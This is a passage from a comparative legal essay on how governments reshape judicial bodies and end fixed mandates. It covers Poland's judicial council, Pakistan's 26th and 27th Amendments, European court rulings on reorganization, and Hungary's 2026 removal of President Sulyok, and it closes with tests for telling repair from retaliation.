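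PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and the coalition that replaced it promised to return the fifteen seats to the judges. In 2024 President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, sent the coalition's first bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, also a PiS ally, vetoed another version on February 19, 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026) reports that Nawrocki offered his own bill and did not rule out a referendum.

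The coalition then found a way to proceed without a new statute. The 2017 law let the Sejm elect any judges it liked, so it could elect those whom other judges preferred. In February the Sejm passed a resolution promising to follow a vote among judges, and it waited for the sitting members' terms to end in May. On May 15 it elected a new list by 235 votes to 18, with five abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm wybrał sędziów do KRS. Pierwsza taka sytuacja od 2018 r*. Judges' assemblies had backed thirteen of the fifteen. The other two came from PiS and the far-right Confederation, because PiS's own law requires the list to include at least one candidate from each party group, according to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS. PiS zbojkotowało głosowanie*.

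The Constitutional Tribunal had ordered the Sejm that week to stop. PiS boycotted the vote and accused the coalition of hypocrisy for using rules it had spent years attacking. The charge is partly fair, but unlike PiS in 2018, the coalition let the old members finish their terms and gave up most of its own choice of new ones.

The list needed three fifths of the votes cast, which was only 155 votes because the PiS deputies were away. If 200 opponents had turned up, 235 votes would not have been enough, but the law then allows a second ballot by absolute majority, which the coalition would have won. A supermajority rule with this fallback does not restrain a coalition or party that has a majority.

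The repair is also fragile, because the resolution does not bind a later Sejm. The new members serve until 2030, and whoever controls the Sejm then can again choose loyalists under the same statute.

### The judges already appointed

Replacing the council did not affect the judges its predecessors had chosen. On October 22, 2026, the Sejm passed a bill on their status by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions, according to UA.News' *Polish Sejm approves law on judges’ status with 231 votes*. The bill would have cancelled the council's recommendations from 2018 to May 2026, except those for trainee judges. The posts would have become vacant, and the new council would have rerun the competitions. Promoted judges would have returned to their earlier posts, though they could have kept working in their current courts until the competitions ended. The bill would have let parties reopen old cases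 only in limited circumstances.

Nawrocki vetoed the bill on November 30. TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową* quotes his main argument, that the constitution makes judges irremovable and an ordinary statute cannot undo their appointments collectively. The objection has some weight, because the bill would have removed many judges from their posts over a fault in the body that picked them, without examining any of them individually, and through the kind of law that PiS used against the council in 2017. But Nawrocki has not explained how people who appear before these judges would get the independent court that European law guarantees them. According to Interia's *Prezydent zawetował ustawę praworządnościową, Żurek komentuje. "Pan Nawrocki śmieje się z Polaków"*, Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek said that the European Court of Human Rights had resumed more than 1,600 cases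 about the PiS-era changes that month.

Overriding a veto takes three fifths of the Sejm's vote, and 231 of 437 votes is about 53%. Żurek says he has another "plan B" but has not described it. Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026) found that some judges predicted disaster and large fines after the veto, while others were relieved that the courts had escaped paralysis.

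At the start of December 2026, Poland had a council that most judges accept and thousands of judges whom the previous councils chose. Some of these judges hold important positions. In July, Nawrocki appointed one of them, Maria Szczepaniec, to head the chamber that replaced the Disciplinary Chamber (Harper 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*).

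### Pakistan's commission loses its judicial majority

Unlike PiS, Pakistan's government had a majority large enough to amend the constitution. The Senate passed the 26th Amendment on the evening of October 20, 2024, and the National Assembly passed it early the next morning. The International Commission of Jurists' *26th Constitutional amendment is a blow to the independence of the judiciary* (2024) criticizes the government for keeping the drafts secret. The Senate vote was 65 to 4 (Radio Pakistan's *Senate passes “The Constitution Twenty-Sixth Amendment Bill, 2024* (2024)). The amendment needed 64 votes, two thirds of the 96 seats, so the government had one vote to spare.

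The amendment rebuilt the Judicial Commission, which nominates judges for the higher courts. These are its members when it fills a Supreme Court seat:

| Members | Before October 2024 | After the 26th Amendment | After the 27th Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6, one of them retired | 5 | 5, at least 2 from the new court |
| Law minister and attorney general | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bar representative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
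| Members of parliament | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Speaker's nominee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 13 |

The amendment added five political seats and took one from the judges. Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024), the government and the opposition each name two of the four members of parliament, and a nomination needs seven votes, a majority of the total membership. Before the amendment, the judges could appoint whomever they agreed on. Afterwards they had five votes. The government could normally count on five as well, from its two officials, its two members of parliament and the Speaker's nominee, so it needed two more for a majority.

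The commission also gained the power to decide which Supreme Court judges could hear constitutional cases, on special "constitutional benches". It used this power immediately, voting seven to five in November 2024 to put Justice Aminuddin Khan at the head of the first such bench. Three of the four judges then on the commission voted against the decision. The government's side had thus chosen who would rule on its laws without adding or removing any judges.

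A third change had a twelve-member parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges, in private and by a two-thirds vote. Until then, the rules had reserved the post for the most senior judge. The sitting chief justice was due to retire four days after the amendment passed, and the text set a shorter deadline for the first choice. The committee passed over Mansoor Ali Shah, who was next in line, and picked Yahya Afridi.

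### A new court above the old one

Thirteen months later, the 27th Amendment turned the constitutional benches into a separate Federal Constitutional Court. The National Assembly approved it by 234 votes to 4, according to Such TV's *President Zardari signs 27th constitutional amendment into law*, and it took effect on November 13, 2025. The new court took over the Supreme Court's constitutional cases, including pending ones such as the petitions against the 26th Amendment. Its rulings on points of law bind the Supreme Court.

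The commission would choose the new court's later judges, but not its first ones. The president appointed the first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, and then the first group of judges, also on the prime minister's advice, in consultation with that chief justice. Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), the clauses that allowed this "shall stand omitted" once the appointments were complete, so later readers of the constitution will find only the commission's procedure.

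Aminuddin Khan became the first chief justice, a post whose holder must retire after three years. The other judges can serve until they are 68, three years longer than Supreme Court judges. The amendment does not fix the number of judges. Parliament can set it by ordinary law, and the president can set it until Parliament does, so packing this court will not require another amendment. Malik (2026), in *FCC puts CJ in charge of bench formation*, reports that in October 2026 the court adopted rules that let its chief justice decide which judges hear each case.

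The new court also changed the balance on the Judicial Commission. The court's chief justice and next most senior judge are automatically members, and the two chief justices jointly chose a third member of the court, Aamer Farooq, for the remaining judicial seat (Dawn's *3 key judicial bodies reconstituted in light of 27th Constitutional Amendment* (2025)). Three of the five judges on the commission therefore owed their place on the new court to the prime minister. With the government's five votes, they have eight, one more than a nomination needs. They may not all vote together, but if they do, the government can approve nominations without votes from the bar, the opposition or the Supreme Court.

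Judges who object have few options. A Supreme Court judge who refuses a seat on the new court is "deemed to have retired". The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) reports that the commission can now have a High Court judge transferred to another province without the judge's consent, and that a judge who refuses faces disciplinary proceedings and cannot hear cases during them.

Shah and another senior Supreme Court judge, Athar Minallah, resigned on the day the amendment became law. Shams Mehmood Mirza, a Lahore High Court judge, resigned two days later, according to Dawn's *Amnesty says 27th Amendment part of ‘sustained attack’ on judicial independence*. The resignations were a clear protest, but they also gave the commission three more vacancies to fill.

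The government's case had some merit. It said it wanted to curb judicial overreach, reduce the backlog and give parliament the kind of role in appointments that other democracies allow. Rothman's objection in Israel also applies to a commission on which judges could choose their own successors, and Pakistan's judges had outright control, while Israel's had only a veto. Even the International Commission of Jurists accepts, in *New report finds effective “judicial capture” in Pakistan* (2026), that appointments had lacked transparency and that the courts had sometimes overstepped. But fixing these problems did not require the prime minister to pick the first judges of the court that would review his government's laws.

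### A gap in the text and an open amendment

Pakistan Link's *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments* (2026) reports the International Commission of Jurists' observation that constitutional amendments, rather than the open removal of judges, did the damage. This made the change much harder to fight in court than Poland's. PiS did not amend the Polish constitution, so judges could still test the party's statute against it and against EU law, and many concluded that the statute failed. In Pakistan, the 27th Amendment also bars every court from questioning a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever".

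Poland's EU membership limits the comparison. Without *A.K.*, Polish judges would have had little legal authority to cite against a Constitutional Tribunal that sided with the government. Pakistan has ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, but no court can enforce it there the way the EU's court can enforce EU law in Poland.

The Polish route may have been worse for court users in one respect, because the legal title of Poland's new judges is still in dispute after eight years. Pakistan's new judges have a secure title, whatever one thinks of how they got it. But a simple majority in the Sejm was enough to change the Polish council's membership in 2026, while Pakistan's opposition would need two thirds of both houses to make a similar change.

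If Article 187 of Poland's constitution had named judges as the electors, PiS would have needed a two-thirds majority to change the rule, and it never had one. Such precision did not help in Pakistan, where the constitution already listed every seat on the commission, because the government had the votes to rewrite the list.

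## European rulings on mandates ended by reorganization

Hungary's data-protection commissioner and the fifteen judges on Poland's judicial council lost their posts through reorganization, not misconduct. Two European courts have had to decide whether a government may end a fixed term early by redesigning the office. Both allow governments to redesign offices, but they have mostly refused to accept this as a reason for removing the people in them.

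The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies EU law. The European Commission can sue member states there, and national courts can ask it how to interpret EU rules. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Individuals bring most of its cases, and it can order a state to pay them. A removed official therefore needs to rely on either an EU rule that protects the office or one of their own human rights.

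### The data-protection commissioner

András Jóri had served a little over half of his six-year mandate when the transitional provisions of Hungary's new constitution ended it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary's main defence was that EU law protected how a data-protection authority worked, not who ran it. The EU directive left each country free to choose its institutional model. Hungary argued that it didn't matter who headed the new authority as long as it took no instructions from anyone. Hungary added that its constitution required the change, and that Jóri disliked the new model and had said he would not lead it.

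The judges agreed that Hungary could redesign the office, but they rejected its case for ending Jóri's term early. If parliament can end a term whenever it redesigns the office, the official has a reason to please politicians from the first day, even if nobody gives an instruction. The court calls this "prior compliance". It held that a state must let the authority serve its full term unless an existing legal ground for removal applies. None did, and Jóri had never formally resigned.

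The old and new bodies also had essentially the same tasks, and the new one took over the old one's files, so Hungary needed a transitional rule that let Jóri finish his term. Hungary could not avoid this by citing its constitution, because a member state's constitution does not exempt it from EU law. Peers (2014), an EU law scholar, found the ruling unsurprising given the court's earlier cases.

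Hungary's best argument was that if the fear of losing office compromises an official, so does the hope of a second term, and nobody thought EU law banned reappointment. The court did not answer this directly, and even took as its comparison the EU's own data-protection supervisor, who can be dismissed only on narrow grounds but can be reappointed. Reappointment comes up once, on a known date, while a reorganization can come at any time, but Hungary was right that both create pressure.

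### Spain's merged regulators

In 2013 Spain merged its telecommunications regulator with the competition authority and several other regulators. That October the government removed the telecommunications regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, about halfway through their six-year terms. They sued, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether the dismissals were compatible with the independence EU law requires of such regulators (EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai*).

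The court answered in October 2016. According to EU Law Radar's summary of the first half of the ruling, a country may merge its telecommunications regulator into a multi-sector authority if the new authority is competent, independent and open to legal challenge. But the merger alone did not justify removing the president and board member early, without rules to ensure that such dismissals did not endanger the regulator's independence.

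This is harder to apply than the ruling on Jóri. One commissioner can become the head of one new authority, but when several regulators merge, the new body needs only one of their presidents. A transitional rule could still give the old members ordinary seats on a temporarily larger board, or leave them in charge of their own sector until their terms end.

EU telecommunications law is unusually strict about dismissing regulators. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) allows a country to dismiss a regulator's head or board members mid-term only if they no longer meet conditions that national law set before their appointment, and it requires the country to make the decision public. Energy law was less strict. According to Agence Europe, the EU court held in a Slovak case in June 2020 that a government may appoint and dismiss the chair of the energy regulator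 as long as the law guarantees the regulator's independence.

### Two lowered retirement ages

On January 1, 2012, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, prosecutors and notaries from 70 to 62. Those already over 62 had to leave on June 30, and those who turned 62 during the year had to leave on December 31, according to agediscrimination.info's *Commission v Hungary*. The government said it wanted a common retirement age across the public-service professions and a better balance between older and younger judges.

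The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-286/12 Commission v Hungary* (2012) found the law disproportionate to those aims. Hungary was already planning to raise the retirement age to 65, so it was forcing people out at 62 who could have worked longer had they been born a few years later. The law was also a poor way to balance judges' ages, because cutting the limit by eight years removes eight years' worth of judges almost at once, after which only one year's worth leaves annually. Openings for young lawyers would have dropped sharply after 2012.

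The court decided this case as age discrimination at work, not as an attack on judicial independence. This made the case easier to win, because nobody had to prove that the government wanted to install its own judges. But the same argument would not help officials who lose their posts for reasons other than age.

Poland's law of December 2017 lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. About a third of them, including the court's First President, would have had to leave early, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), which describes the dispute as background. The president of the republic had discretion to let individual judges stay longer. Poland too said it was bringing judges into line with the general retirement age.

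In June 2019 the EU court held that lowering the retirement age to 65 for sitting judges breached the EU treaty's guarantee of independent courts. This time the court doubted the government's stated aim, because a government that only wanted judges to retire at 65 wouldn't need the power to exempt the ones it chose.

### András Baka and the renamed court

Hungary's parliament elected András Baka president of the Supreme Court in June 2009 for a six-year term. He had spent seventeen years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights. He also chaired the National Council of Justice, which gave him a statutory duty to comment on bills about the courts. In 2011 he criticized several of the Orbán alliance's reforms, including a lower retirement age for judges. He and other court presidents calculated that this change would remove 274 judges, a tenth of the total.

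Hungary's new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name. The European Court of Human Rights' *Baka v. Hungary* (2016) gives a detailed chronology of the months that followed. In April 2011 a Fidesz politician said on the radio that only the court's name would change and that its president, Baka, would stay. In October the state secretary for justice said much the same. On November 3 Baka told parliament that a bill on court administration would create an "unconstitutional" concentration of power. Between November 19 and 23, members of parliament proposed ending his mandate, and it ended on January 1, 2012, three and a half years early.

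Baka could not stand for the new post either. Parliament had added a requirement of five years' service as a judge in Hungary, and years at an international court did not count. He stayed on as head of one of the Kúria's civil divisions.

The Strasbourg court found two violations, each by fifteen votes to two. One concerned the right to have a court hear disputes about "civil rights". Under the court's earlier case law, a state can deny public servants this right only if national law expressly bars people in that post from going to court, and only for objective reasons. Hungarian law instead allowed a dismissed court president to appeal to a special tribunal. But parliament ended Baka's mandate through the constitution's transitional provisions, which no Hungarian court could review.

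Hungary argued that the law ending Baka's term also excluded him from access to a court. The judges looked instead at the law before that change, because otherwise a parliament could remove anyone it liked and bar them from court in the same law. They held that Baka had an arguable right under Hungarian law to serve six years as president, and that the convention entitled him to have a court examine his removal. They did not hold that he had a human right to remain president.

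The other violation concerned freedom of expression. The court thought the sequence of events was enough to suggest that Baka had lost his job because of his criticism, so it asked Hungary to prove otherwise. Hungary replied that the job had ceased to exist because someone else now managed the courts. The judges were not persuaded, reasoning that if Baka was fit to do both jobs in 2009, losing one did not make him unfit for the other. They also noted that the Kúria's main new power was only to review local government rules.

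One dissenter, Aleš Pejchal, thought that no court can review why members of parliament vote as they do. Another, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, agreed that Hungary had interfered with judicial independence without justification, but thought the case did not belong in a human rights court. He reasoned that fixed terms for judges exist to protect the public and do not give a judge a personal right to keep public power, so the case was a dispute between two branches of the Hungarian state. He also argued that Baka had spoken officially, because his post required it, and that performing an official duty is not exercising a personal freedom.

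Wojtyczek is right about the purpose of fixed terms, but his conclusion leaves no one able to defend the public's interest in court. A parliament able to amend the constitution could then remove any judge it wanted. He is more convincing about motive. He suspected that the alliance wanted to replace Baka with someone closer to its views, not to punish him for past speeches. If so, a court president who had kept quiet might also have lost the job, and would have had no free-speech claim.

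### Jan Grzęda's council seat

Jan Grzęda, a judge of Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, joined the National Council of the Judiciary in 2016 for a four-year term. In March 2018 the Sejm elected its own judges to the council, and his mandate ended that day, though nobody officially told him. His case was weaker than Baka's because the law removed all the elected judge-members rather than singling him out, and because he kept his job as a judge. In *Saying Less is Sometimes More (even in Rule-of-Law Cases)*, Kosar and Leloup say the precise question is whether the right to a court covers the loss of a council seat when the person remains a judge.

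The European Court of Human Rights held, by sixteen votes to one, that the right of access to a court protects members of a judicial council whose mandates are ended early by a reform. It reasoned that fair appointments require the council that recommends judges to be independent of politicians, so its members need safeguards similar to those for judges who face dismissal. The court accepted that a state may exclude access to a court implicitly as well as expressly, which made part of its earlier test easier for governments to meet. But it found no objective reason for the exclusion in this case, because the reform had damaged the council's independence.

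Wojtyczek cast the only vote against. His argument in *Baka* fits this case even better, since a council seat is little more than a share of public power. But the majority's reasoning has consequences beyond courts, because they extended the principle of independence to the people who choose judges. That would have helped members of other selection bodies that governments restructured.

Three months later, in *Żurek v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights applied the ruling to Waldemar Żurek, who had been the old council's spokesperson and is now justice minister. It also found that Poland had violated his freedom of expression.

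### A working test

Neither court has set out a single test for both legal systems, but the six main rulings support one with three questions:

- Does the government have a genuine reason for the change, and does the law it passed fit that reason?
- Does a transitional rule let sitting members finish their mandates, or move them to an equivalent post?
- Can a member who still loses office challenge the loss before an independent court?

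The transitional rule matters most. In Jóri's case, the EU court did not decide whether Hungary had an honest reason for preferring an authority to a commissioner, because even an honest reform had to let him finish his term. With a good rule, judges also don't have to determine a parliament's motives, which is difficult. The International Bar Association proposed such a rule in 1982, and the Strasbourg court quoted it in *Baka*. It says that a law reorganizing courts must not affect the judges serving in them, except by transferring them to another court of the same status.

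The break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission would fail this test, though there were good reasons for it, because most of the commissioners lost their seats. The retirement age Britain set for judges in 1959 would pass because it applied only to new appointees.

The test has gaps. The EU court relied partly on the fact that Jóri's successor did the same work, so a government that abolishes a function entirely might have a better defence. EU law also protects some offices much more than others, as the Slovak energy case shows. The test also doesn't cover added seats. When Hungary enlarged its Constitutional Court, no sitting judge lost a mandate, so none could have brought a claim like Baka's.

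### What the winners received

| Who lost office | When | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian judges and prosecutors | 2012 | November 2012 | Right to return, with compensation |
| Jóri | December 2011 | April 2014 | Finding of a breach, no return to office |
| Lorenzo and Ormaetxea | October 2013 | October 2016 | Remedy left to the Spanish court |
| Baka | January 2012 | June 2016 | €70,000, plus €30,000 for costs |
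| Polish Supreme Court judges | 2018 | Interim order in 2018, judgment in June 2019 | Return to the bench |
| Grzęda | March 2018 | March 2022 | Finding of a violation, no damages for non-financial harm |

The Polish Supreme Court judges did best, because the EU court acted before it had decided the case. In late 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend the lower retirement age. Before the EU court gave its judgment, parliament limited the lower age to judges who joined the Supreme Court from 2019 and let the others return.

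In Hungary, a law of March 2013 replaced the sudden cut in the retirement age with a gradual move to 65. It offered the retired judges and prosecutors their posts back, with compensation, and the European Commission (2013) closed the case that November. But people who had led a court could return to that position only if nobody else had filled it, so Hungary could keep the new court leaders even though it restored many careers. This exception was serious because the court presidents had counted 228 judges in 2011 who would have to leave first, and 121 of them had administrative or supervisory duties.

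In Lorenzo and Ormaetxea's case, the EU court only interpreted the directive. The Spanish court then had to decide whether to reinstate them, annul the dismissals or award compensation, according to Competition Policy International's *Spain illegal dismissals pose threat to restructuring at CNMC*.

Baka had asked for about €742,500 in lost salary and benefits and €20,000 for the harm to his career and reputation. The Strasbourg court awarded him €70,000 for both, a small amount for a government to pay for control of a supreme court. The judgment came a year and a day after his original term would have ended, so an order to reinstate him would have been hard to justify. Grzęda's judgment came more than two years after his term would have ended. The court found that the ruling itself sufficiently compensated Grzęda's non-financial harm, although it awarded Żurek damages for the same kind of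 harm.

Jóri's case came closest to a direct order of reinstatement. The judgment arrived with almost six months of his term left, and Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* concluded that it implied his reinstatement. But the EU court rules only on whether a state has broken EU law, and the state must then work out how to comply. Hungary had warned that it could comply only by dismissing Jóri's successor, Attila Péterfalvi, which would repeat the breach. The judges left that question for later and refused Hungary's request to declare that the judgment did not affect Péterfalvi's position.

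Hungary's point was self-serving, since it had created the problem itself, but it was not foolish. A rule that protects every mandate also protects the people who replaced those unlawfully removed, and their claim to stay grows stronger the longer a case takes. (Hungary's new government faced this difficulty in 2026, when it wanted Orbán's appointees out.)

Payments and declarations also leave the body's membership unchanged. Grzęda won in March 2022, but members chosen by politicians filled the Polish council until May 2026, and it kept recommending judges. Days before the ruling, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had declared parts of the convention's fair-trial article incompatible with the Polish constitution, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland violated rights of judge removed as part of government reforms* (2022). The government could therefore cite a domestic ruling if it chose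 to do nothing.

Interim orders can prevent this, but only if the government obeys them. In April 2020 the EU court told Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's powers over judges, but the chamber continued to lift judges' immunity from prosecution. Poland also failed to comply with a second order, and in October 2021 the court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day.

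## Hungary's 2026 amendment and the problem of undoing a packed body

When Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on April 12, 2026, people chosen by Orbán's majority held the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the Kúria and the prosecution service. Several had years left to serve, and the European rulings on Jóri and Baka made it risky to cut their terms short. But Tisza had won two thirds of the seats in parliament, so it could amend the constitution without other parties' votes.

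Tisza owed that majority partly to the election system Orbán left behind. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Special Feature* that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, while in 2022 Fidesz won about 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

Magyar told the senior office-holders to resign by May 31, and none did. His main target was Tamás Sulyok, the president of the republic, whom parliament had elected in 2024. The president has few powers but can return a bill to parliament once or send it to the Constitutional Court before signing it. With Fidesz's judges on the Court, such referrals could have held up much of Tisza's program.

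### What the amendment changed

Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment on July 13.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The president's term ends | Sulyok alone | He leaves office in July |
| Constitutional judges leave at 70 | All judges, including sitting ones | Four of fifteen leave on September 1 |
| The judges elect the Court's president | Future presidents of the Court | Parliament loses the choice |
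| The Court regains full review of budget and tax laws | The whole Court | Nobody loses office |
| The Fiscal Council loses its veto | The whole council | Parliament can pass a budget without its consent |
| Judges can start the removal of the heads of the Kúria and the national court office | Present and future heads | None until parliament adopts detailed rules |
| Nobody with 12 years in parliament can stand again | All politicians | Many Fidesz politicians cannot run at the next election |

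Only the first provision is openly about one person. The age limit is a general rule, common in Europe, but a separate transitional clause applied it to sitting judges, so everyone knew which four would have to leave. One was the Court's president, Péter Polt. Fidesz counts a fifth judge, Csaba Hende. One of its politicians said in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) that the government had removed Hende because of his twelve years in parliament.

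The limit on members of parliament is also worded generally, but Tisza is new and has few long-serving politicians, so for now the limit mostly affects its opponents.

### Sulyok's two appeals

On May 29 Sulyok asked the Venice Commission whether parliament could remove him without finding that he had broken the law. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end public officials' terms. No draft amendment existed yet, and the Court had held since 1990 that it gives abstract interpretations of the constitution only when there is a concrete problem.

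The Court never answered, because on June 19 seven of its judges asked to withdraw over a conflict of interest and its president took the case off the agenda. The conflict was real, since the answer could have affected the judges' own terms. Israel's justices, however, heard a case about their own selection committee despite a similar conflict. Sulyok accepted the decision, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian president suffers major setback as Constitutional Court sidelines petition* (2026).

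The Court could hardly have stopped Tisza's amendment later either, because Orbán's alliance had barred it in 2013 from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment or face impeachment, as ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026) explains. He signed on July 18 and said in a video that any successor would be illegitimate, according to The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*, an essay sympathetic to Magyar. His term ended the next day, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). About four months after the election, parliament chose András Baka to replace him. Orbán's alliance had removed Baka from the Supreme Court through a constitutional provision much like the one that removed Sulyok.

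The Venice Commission sent a delegation to Budapest on July 2 and planned to deal with the case in October. It visited again at the end of October, and the government added questions about its planned new constitution. On November 27, Sereg (2026) reported in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Commission had not yet adopted an opinion and would consider one at its session of December 11–12. If the Commission adopts it then, the opinion will come almost five months after Sulyok left office.

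In 2024 the Commission concluded that Poland could not summarily dismiss judges appointed under the previous government, because restoring the rule of law must not violate it. The Bulwark suspects that this deterred Tisza from removing all of Orbán's constitutional judges. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), interprets the Commission's March 2026 opinion on Poland as allowing early removal under four conditions: the government gives clear public reasons, it consults widely first, the harm to those removed is proportionate, and an independent procedure selects their successors.

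The European Commission has been less hesitant. In November its commissioner for the rule of law, Michael McGrath, spoke in the European Parliament and praised Hungary's reforms, according to Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026). Fidesz's Kinga Gál replied that the EU was celebrating measures meant to make opposition impossible.

### Chronowski's defense

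The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Her argument has four main premises:

- A president must stand above party politics, and Sulyok had lost the credibility to do so. In April 2025 he signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend some dual nationals' citizenship and prepared the way for a ban on Budapest Pride. He objected to a constitutional change only when his own job was at risk.
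- The ordinary impeachment procedure was a dead end.
- Tisza had promised the removal in its manifesto.
- The step was narrow. It left the rules for electing presidents unchanged, let Sulyok stand again, and limited his successor's term to the period before a new constitution, or five years at most.

She concludes that the removal was acceptable as an exception, because it helped to restore a constitutional order that Sulyok had failed to defend.

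The premise about impeachment is strong, because the Constitutional Court would have decided the case, and Fidesz had chosen its judges. The claim that the step was temporary is weaker, because Sulyok's removal is permanent even if his successor's term is short.

Chronowski also argues that the clause is not a true law against one person, because such laws are usually worded as if they were general and this one makes its target plain. That openness makes the clause more honest, but it is still aimed at one person. The Helsinki Committee's position is easier to defend. It calls the clause a tailor-made measure and says that such a measure can be permissible if no milder means exists.

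Her precedents also weaken her argument. She points out that Hungary's constitution already contains personal clauses, including the ones that ended Baka's and Jóri's terms, but European courts ruled against Hungary in both cases. She replies that those clauses damaged the rule of law while this one restores it. That may well be true, but her defense then depends on trusting the government's purpose, and Orbán's government also said it was improving the constitution.

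### Two groups that wanted a slower process

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that Tisza had a mandate to undo Fidesz's "arbitrary stacking" of state institutions. It objects that the government bypassed impeachment, gave the public five days to comment on the draft, and copied Fidesz's 2011 method of forcing out senior judges by lowering the retirement age.

The comparison is fair on method, since both governments applied a new age limit to people already in office. But Fidesz set its limit at 62, while Tisza restored the limit of 70 from the political compromise of 1989. Human Rights Watch itself notes that Fidesz had lifted that limit so that five of its preferred constitutional judges could stay.

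The Helsinki Committee also objected to the haste. Hungarian law requires at least eight days for public comment on draft legislation, and the Committee argues that this rule covers constitutional amendments. It was even more critical of the official explanation. The general part of the explanation was a single sentence, the section on the judges mostly repeated the amendment's text, and the reason given for removing Sulyok was a "serious loss of public trust". The Committee wanted the government to list what he had done or failed to do. Detailed reasons would help people tell a repair from a takeover, and make it harder for a later majority to use the amendment as a precedent for something worse.

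The Committee thought the government was doing too little about the Constitutional Court. It proposed ending the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition participation, while letting those judges stand again under new rules that gave the opposition a real role. This fits the reason for intervening much better than an age limit does, because judges aged 60 and 71 may owe their seats to the same one-party vote, yet the amendment removed only the older one.

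The proposal is risky, though, because it would have given Tisza many more seats to fill at once. Without the new selection rules, Tisza could have packed the Court. The Committee recognized this and said such a removal would be acceptable only if parliament adopted those rules at the same time. It also conceded that the government's milder option kept the Court running.

### Sulyok's own case

Sulyok (2026), in *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*, starts from the rule that a Hungarian president is accountable for breaking the law, not for political failings. Two thirds of parliament can begin an impeachment, but the Constitutional Court can remove the president only if it finds an intentional violation. The government had not alleged one. It called Sulyok unworthy and unpopular and cited its election victory. In his view, its plan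 to amend the constitution showed that it had no legal ground to remove him under the existing one.

He adds that nobody had rigged the rules in the president's favor. Hungary has elected its presidents in essentially the same way since 1990 and has never required agreement between the parties. Removing the president therefore could not correct an improper appointment. The president's term is meant to outlast a parliament so that he is protected from its majority. If parliament can end the term anyway, future presidents will hesitate to use their powers. He concludes that reforms may change the office for future presidents but may not remove the current one.

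His argument about the appointment rules is his best, and it distinguishes his case from that of the constitutional judges. His use of EU law is less convincing because he relies on the judgment in Jóri's case, and no directive like the one that protected Jóri covers presidents.

Fidesz gave the Venice Commission a similar analysis. The Bulwark finds this hypocritical, given how Fidesz treated Baka, but accepts that hypocrisy doesn't matter if the legal argument is sound.

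### Daly on "good" court-packing

Daly (2022) thinks packing can sometimes repair a damaged democracy. In *"Good" Court-Packing?*, he suggests looking at five things: the country's democratic situation, how fully the government explains its purpose, whether a less drastic reform would work, how open the process is, and how likely later governments are to repeat the move.

His main warning comes from Argentina. In 1983 Raúl Alfonsín became president after a military dictatorship and inherited its Supreme Court. The judges resigned when his plan to remove them by decree became public. The judges he appointed in their place had considerable support from both main parties and were independent enough to reject his government's claim that an economic emergency let it cut pensions without Congress. By the end of his presidency the purge looked like a success.

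Menem enlarged the court in 1990, asking why he should be the only president in fifty years "who hasn't had his own court". His court reversed much of its predecessor's work. After 2003, Néstor Kirchner had allies in Congress pursue the impeachment of Menem's appointees, although he also accepted limits on his power to appoint judges.

Daly blames Alfonsín's process for letting his successors treat the purge of the court as normal. Alfonsín never fully explained to the public why the purge was exceptional, and he used an informal method when impeachment was available. Daly's claim is hard to prove, because earlier governments had purged the same court five times between 1946 and 1976, and Daly admits that Menem might have packed it anyway. But Hungary's government also left out this kind of explanation in 2026.

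### Four tests for a repair

Daly's analysis and the dispute in Hungary suggest four tests for separating repair from retaliation:

- Had someone captured the body before, by changing its rules?
- Does the remedy go no further than the damage?
- Will fairer rules govern the choice of new members?
- Does anyone outside the governing majority have to agree?

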